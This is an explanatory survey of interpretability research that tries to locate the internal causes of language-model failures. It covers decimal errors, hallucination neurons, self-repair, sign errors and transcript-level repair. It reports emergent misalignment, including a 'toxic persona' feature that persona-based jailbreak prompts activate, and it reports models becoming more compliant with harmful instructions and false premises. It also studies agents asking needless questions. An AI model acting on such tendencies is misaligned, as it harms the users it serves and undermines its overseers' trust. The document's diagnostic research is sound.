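Some language models have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.8. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce studied this error with Monitor, which Steinhardt's *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* describes as an interface built on automatically written descriptions of neurons. They linked the error to groups of neurons associated with dates and Bible verses. The link makes sense because 11 September comes after 8 September, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8.

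It is less clear that these neurons are in a wrong state. If a neuron stands for "this is a date", it misrepresents a question about decimals, but if it stands for "this could be a date", it is correct, and the error is that the neuron influences the answer too much.

In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) traced the same mistake in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to a different kind of part. The model made the mistake when the question came in a chat or question-and-answer format, but answered correctly in a simpler format. This gives investigators a correct run of the same network on nearly the same question, which they usually lack.

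Sandoval traced the failure to the attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) of layer 10. Intervening on any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads repaired the error completely, while intervening on seven or fewer did not repair it at all. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight heads from 16, all equally small repairs, and each head is absent from half of them. The failure can therefore be traced to a group of heads in one layer, but not to any single head in that group.

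The sparse-autoencoder features active in the two formats overlapped by only 10% at layer 7 but by 80% at layer 10, where certain features were 1.5 times as strong in the failing formats. Whether an answer is right may therefore depend partly on how strongly shared features are active, not only on which features are active.

### Neurons that predict false answers

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict hallucinations in six models. They collected several answers to each of many trivia questions, sorted the answers into true and false, and measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model produced the answer. They then trained a classifier to predict false answers, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. They called the neurons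 with positive weights H-neurons.

The H-neurons made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons in a model. In Llama-3.3-70B, a classifier that used them was right on 82.7% of answers to trivia questions, compared with 68.4% for one that used the same number of random neurons. On questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine, the figures were 96.7% and 69.6%. But in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, H-neurons did worse than random ones on questions about invented things, at 43.1% against 50.6%.

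To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, give up correct answers when a user objected, and obey harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent a tendency to comply with the user, and that hallucination is one result of it. If so, an H-neuron active during a false answer represents that tendency rather than the fact the answer gets wrong, so it doesn't misrepresent the fact.

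Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two models with four billion parameters. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. Prediction worked again, and very well for biomedical questions, but the causal effect was small. Switching off nine H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%.

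Removing "hallucination neurons" made answers *less* accurate, possibly because Cavus and colleagues counted every refusal as a wrong answer. A model that complied less might more often refuse to guess, and so lose the correct answers it used to get by luck. They did not test this explanation.

Their more important finding is that other neurons would have worked in place of the H-neurons. Of 22 H-neurons in Gemma, 19 had activations strongly correlated (above 0.7) with those of neurons the classifier had left out. Suppose that two neurons always have the same activation and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. Gao and colleagues' penalty adds up the sizes of the weights, so it is 1 whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets half. Small chance differences in the data then determine which neuron appears on the list. A penalty on the *squares* of the weights is 1 if one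 neuron gets all the weight and 0.5 if each gets half, so it favours splitting the weight.

When Cavus and colleagues switched to the squared penalty, at most a quarter of the H-neurons for any set of questions remained among the top-ranked neurons. No neuron was on the lists for all three sets of questions. The H-neurons are therefore useful for detecting hallucinations, but not for locating where in the network they happen.

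Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, doubt that a failure must originate in a single layer. They translated the running vector at each layer into the words it most favoured. In one example, a small model gave the financial meaning of "bank" even though the text included the word "river". The early layers favoured words to do with rivers, but the vector drifted towards finance in later ones. On this account, a hallucination is a gradual drift, across several layers, towards words that often occurred together in training. The evidence is limited, since all four main test models had about a billion parameters or fewer, and the main comparison with other methods used a language model to judge which explanations were most faithful.

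### Narrow training and widespread misconduct

Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models then behaved badly on unrelated topics too, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that other researchers got the same result by training models on bad medical, financial and extreme sports advice. The failure looks very hard to trace to a single state, because one kind of training example changes so much behaviour.

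Yet OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a few sparse-autoencoder features have a large influence on emergent misalignment. Of the features the researchers tested, number 10 most effectively made the original model misaligned when strengthened. The training texts that activated this feature most were quotations from morally questionable characters. It also activated strongly on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by giving the model a different character to play. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature.

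Strengthening a feature shows that it can switch misconduct on, but not where the bad training stored the tendency. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested the two separately. It extracted a small set of directions associated with personas from a model before any bad training, then intervened on them in four ways.

| Intervention on the persona directions | Result |
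|---|---|
| Add them to the activations of the untouched model | More misalignment than bad training produces |
| Remove them from the activations throughout bad training | No misaligned answers |
| Remove them from the activations after bad training | About a third of the misalignment disappears |
| Prevent the weights from changing along them during bad training | 26.6% of answers misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction |

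A small example shows how training can store misconduct in different directions from the one that switches it on, as in the last result. Suppose that the persona direction switches on the misconduct, and that one neuron adds 2 units of this direction to the running vector for each unit of its activation. Before the bad training, the neuron's activation is 0.1, so it adds 0.2 units. Training then changes *earlier* weights, which write in other directions that this neuron reads, and its activation rises to 1.5. It now adds 3 units, although its own outgoing weights have not changed.

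The four results are not strictly comparable, because the experiments that restricted the weights trained fewer kinds of matrix than those that altered the activations. Removing the directions throughout training may also have left the model unable to represent a bad character at all, a possibility the researchers did not check. But the contrast between the first and last rows is a good reason not to assume that a successful switch reveals the stored cause.

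The same switch also probably does not work for every misaligned model. Anna Soligo and colleagues had found very similar misalignment directions in models trained on different bad data. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) tested a version of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on bad medical advice, and found that removing that model's own misalignment direction reduced its misconduct, while removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code increased it. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) likewise found separate directions for separate subjects in its models, and no single direction for "evilness".

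*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes training that penalised the use of selected features. This suppressed emergent misalignment, but with longer training the misalignment could return through other directions in the same layer. Blocking a larger set of features reduced it again. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical about emergent misalignment as a whole. It found that misalignment, and recovery from it, depended heavily on superficial properties of the training data, such as response length, and it reports only limited evidence of stable internal signs. So investigators may be able to identify a direction that largely controls one model's misconduct after one kind of training, but they have to look for it again in the next model.

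### When later layers make up for a loss

The effect of removing a part can be much smaller than the part's normal contribution, as it was with the six neurons for "an". In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues described *self-repair* in language models, in which later layers make up for some of what a removed part contributed.

Suppose that two blocks push a model towards a wrong answer, and the wrong answer wins if their combined push is above 3. The earlier block contributes A = 4. The later block reads the running vector and contributes less when the earlier one has already done most of the work:

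B = 4 − 0.75A

In the intact model B is 1, so the total is 5 and the answer is wrong.

| Intervention | A | B | Total push | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 5 | Wrong |
| Remove A | 0 | 4 | 4 | Wrong |
| Remove B | 4 | 0 | 4 | Wrong |
| Remove A and hold B at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Right |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 | Right |

The earlier block supplied 4 of the 5 units, but removing it lowers the total by only 1, the same as removing the later block. Removing the earlier block while holding the later one at its original value reveals the earlier block's direct contribution of 4 units. This is a fair measure of what the block did in the original run, but it doesn't show what would happen if an engineer deleted it.

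Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, found some evidence of this kind of redundancy in an unusually precise failure. In long calculations, models sometimes write one wrong plus or minus sign and do everything else correctly. For example, one wrong sign led Qwen-2.5-72B to give 323 instead of 83 for the determinant of a matrix (a single number calculated from its entries). They collected such errors from five models on two tasks, determinants and integration by parts. They replayed each model's solution up to the wrong sign and measured, at every layer, how strongly the running vector favoured the sign the model was about to write.

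In all five models, the preference for the wrong sign usually peaked in the last quarter of the layers (in 70% to 100% of errors, depending on the model and task). Removing the contribution of any single layer had almost no effect, except at the last layers of Llama-3.3-70B. Removing five layers together greatly weakened the preference in Llama, and in Qwen on determinants.

Agarwal and colleagues then subtracted a "minus" direction at the layers they had identified. On determinants, the strongest subtraction changed the following shares of signs.

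| Model | Minus signs in wrong solutions | Minus signs in correct solutions | Plus signs in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 63% | 79% |
| Phi-4-14B | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% | 42% | 0% |

Random directions of the same size changed only one sign in 923 attempts across both tasks, so the effect is specific to this direction. But the direction represents "minus" rather than an error. In Llama, it turned nearly every correct minus sign into a plus and changed no correct plus signs. The same layers produce both correct and incorrect signs, and patching in their average activation from correct solutions fixed almost no errors. Investigators can therefore identify the state component that produced the wrong sign without finding anything in it that distinguishes an error from a correct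 answer.

In Phi-4, almost every error peaked late, yet subtracting the direction hardly ever changed a sign. About 15 layers contributed to the sign. On determinants, the wrong sign typically led by 17.8 logits (the scores a model turns into probabilities), which made it about 50 million times as likely as the correct one. Removing the contributions of the top 15 layers reduced this lead by only 1.34 logits.

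Redundancy and the size of the lead seem to explain Phi-4's resistance to subtraction better than the type of layer does. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that subtraction works better on layers that always push towards minus than on layers that amplify whichever sign is already ahead. Their results don't fit this well, because Llama's layers are the clearest amplifiers in the study, and subtraction reversed 13 of its 14 minus signs in new integration errors.

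### An agent that asks unnecessary questions

Human supervisors step in when an AI agent does something wrong. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) uses those interventions to find out where in the network to look. The agent sees three items and a one-line request, such as to send the draft addressed to Sam, and must either act on one item or ask a question. It fails if it asks which draft the user means when only one is addressed to Sam. For consistency, a program that followed a fixed rule stood in for the supervisor, and people who checked samples of its decisions nearly always agreed with them.

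The researchers screened 13 families of models and kept the five that sometimes asked and sometimes acted on clear requests. For each layer, they trained a probe on the state just before the model's reply to predict whether it would ask or act. The probe's weights gave them a direction, d, of length 1. They then changed the activations h along that direction alone:

h′ = h + (t − h·d)d

Here h·d measures how far the state already lies along d, and t is the value the researchers want. If h·d averages 5 before a question and 1 before an action, the mild dose sets t to 1. The strong dose sets t to −3, overshooting 1 by the same gap of 4. The researchers chose the layer and dose on training examples, then tested them once on new examples.

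| Model | Layer chosen | Unnecessary questions turned into actions, strong dose | Mild dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 of 36 | 97% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 21 of 26 | 83% | 12% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21 of 32 | 72% | 20% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 22 of 40 | 95% | 16% |
| Phi-4 | 22 of 40 | 100% | 75% |

Random directions changed none of the decisions at these layers, although the researchers tested them only at the mild dose. Intervening at much earlier layers had little or no effect, even where a probe could already predict the decision. The researchers call the layers where the intervention works the *causal band*.

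A second probe measured whether the model represented the request as ambiguous. By this measure, four of the five models correctly represented the request as clear and asked a question anyway. In the two models where the researchers tried changing this representation, the decision almost never changed. So the fault in these models was in how the decision used, or failed to use, a true state about the request, and they had no false state about it to find. In Phi-4, by contrast, the unnecessary questions came with signs of uncertainty.

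Zavattari and colleagues reduced the failure in Qwen by changing its activations only when the two probes disagreed, meaning the request looked clear but the model was about to ask a question. In three runs of 200 tasks, failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. Telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions made the failure worse.

They then tried to make the repair permanent by training the weights on the supervisor's corrections. In one version, training could change only the layers around the causal band, and in the other it could change every layer. To count as successful, a repair had to halve the supervisor's interventions, halve a wider measure of the supervisor's workload, preserve nearly all *necessary* questions, and leave general ability intact.

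In Qwen, the confined repair passed every test in all three runs. After the unrestricted repair, the model stopped asking 11 to 14 of about 100 necessary questions in each run, apparently because it had learned to ask less in general. In Gemma, the unrestricted repair passed, but after the confined repair the model never asked anything, even when the request was truly ambiguous.

The number of trainable layers partly explains the difference between the two models. With three trainable layers, Gemma could not learn the corrections. With eight to 12, it learned the crude rule "never ask". It needed 18 of its 26 layers to learn to ask when the request was ambiguous and act when it was clear. Qwen needed only eight of its 36 layers to learn the full rule. These results don't explain why Gemma needed so many more.

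The researchers proposed that a confined repair might work when the direction for asking has little overlap with the direction for a general style of replying with questions. The overlap was considerable in Gemma (a cosine similarity of 0.52) but slight in Qwen (0.12). OLMo-3 had the lowest overlap, at 0.07, but its confined repair lost 15 necessary questions while the unrestricted one lost none.

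Their revised rule was based on depth, since the effect of the intervention peaked near the middle of OLMo-3 and much later in Qwen and Gemma. Both rules correctly predicted that the confined repair would fail in Mistral-Nemo. For Phi-4, the overlap rule predicted success, while the depth rule predicted that too many necessary questions would disappear. Phi-4 kept enough of these questions, but the supervisor's workload fell by only 28%, so both predictions were wrong. The researchers had agreed in advance on when to stop, and did not propose a third rule.

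One reason for the failures is that two models cannot support a rule. Qwen and Gemma differ in countless ways, and any of these would have fitted the first results equally well. Another is that the outcome isn't a fixed property of the model. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure on Phi-4, the workload fell by 49.5% in the second run and 72% in the third, which passed every test. The way they measured workload added to the variation:

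workload = (tasks watched + 2 × interventions) / all tasks

In Phi-4's first run, the supervisor watched 61 of 200 tasks and intervened in 10, so the workload was (61 + 20)/200, or 0.405. Most of the workload came from watching, so it fell slowly even though the repair cut the model's failures from 28 to 10.

Zavattari and colleagues had started with a different failure, in which agents asked a reasonable question, received the answer and then asked again. Three models did this in 45% to 67% of tasks. The researchers found that the software around the model had left the model's earlier question out of its input. When they included the question, the failure disappeared in both models they retested. The cause was in the software, so searching the network for a faulty state would not have found it.

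### Failures in a written step

An agent also leaves a transcript of its reasoning, its tool use and the results. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of a failure in that transcript instead of inside the network. It replaces one step of a failed run with a corrected version and works out what would happen in the steps that follow. If any of three proposed corrections leads to success, it counts the step as responsible for the failure.

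| Task | Failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 330 | 52.4% |
| Programming | 488 | 41.2% |
| Medical questions with web search | 335 | 44.5% |
| Difficult questions with web search | 146 | 21.9% |

In total, they repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). In a large share of the failures, only one to three steps counted as responsible. The repair rate was lowest for difficult web searches, because correcting a reasoning step doesn't help much if the agent never found the information it needed.

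These figures probably overstate how many failures have a local cause. Only the programming task had an automatic test of the repaired run. In the other tasks, a language model judged or predicted the outcome. The model that proposed the corrections also saw the right answer, though it was told not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues withheld the answer, the success rate of individual proposals fell from 63% to 41% on the difficult web questions, but it barely changed in mathematics and rose in programming.

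A step can also count as responsible without containing the mistake. Suppose an agent must work out how many eggs remain when someone takes 6 from three boxes of 12. It writes "3 × 12 = 38" and then "38 − 6 = 32". Correcting the first step to 36 leads to the right answer, 30. So does replacing the second with "the total should be 36, and 36 − 6 = 30". Both steps therefore count as responsible, but only the first contains a mistake. A reader can find it by checking each line, because the steps of a transcript have meanings anyone can read. The same ambiguity was much harder to resolve in the small network with two hidden units, because hidden units have no such readable meanings.

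Tracing a sign error in the transcript leads to one wrong character, but tracing it inside Phi-4 leads to about 15 layers that contributed to that character. An engineer who needs only the right determinant can correct the character and let the model continue. This doesn't change the weights, so the model may well make the same mistake in the next calculation.
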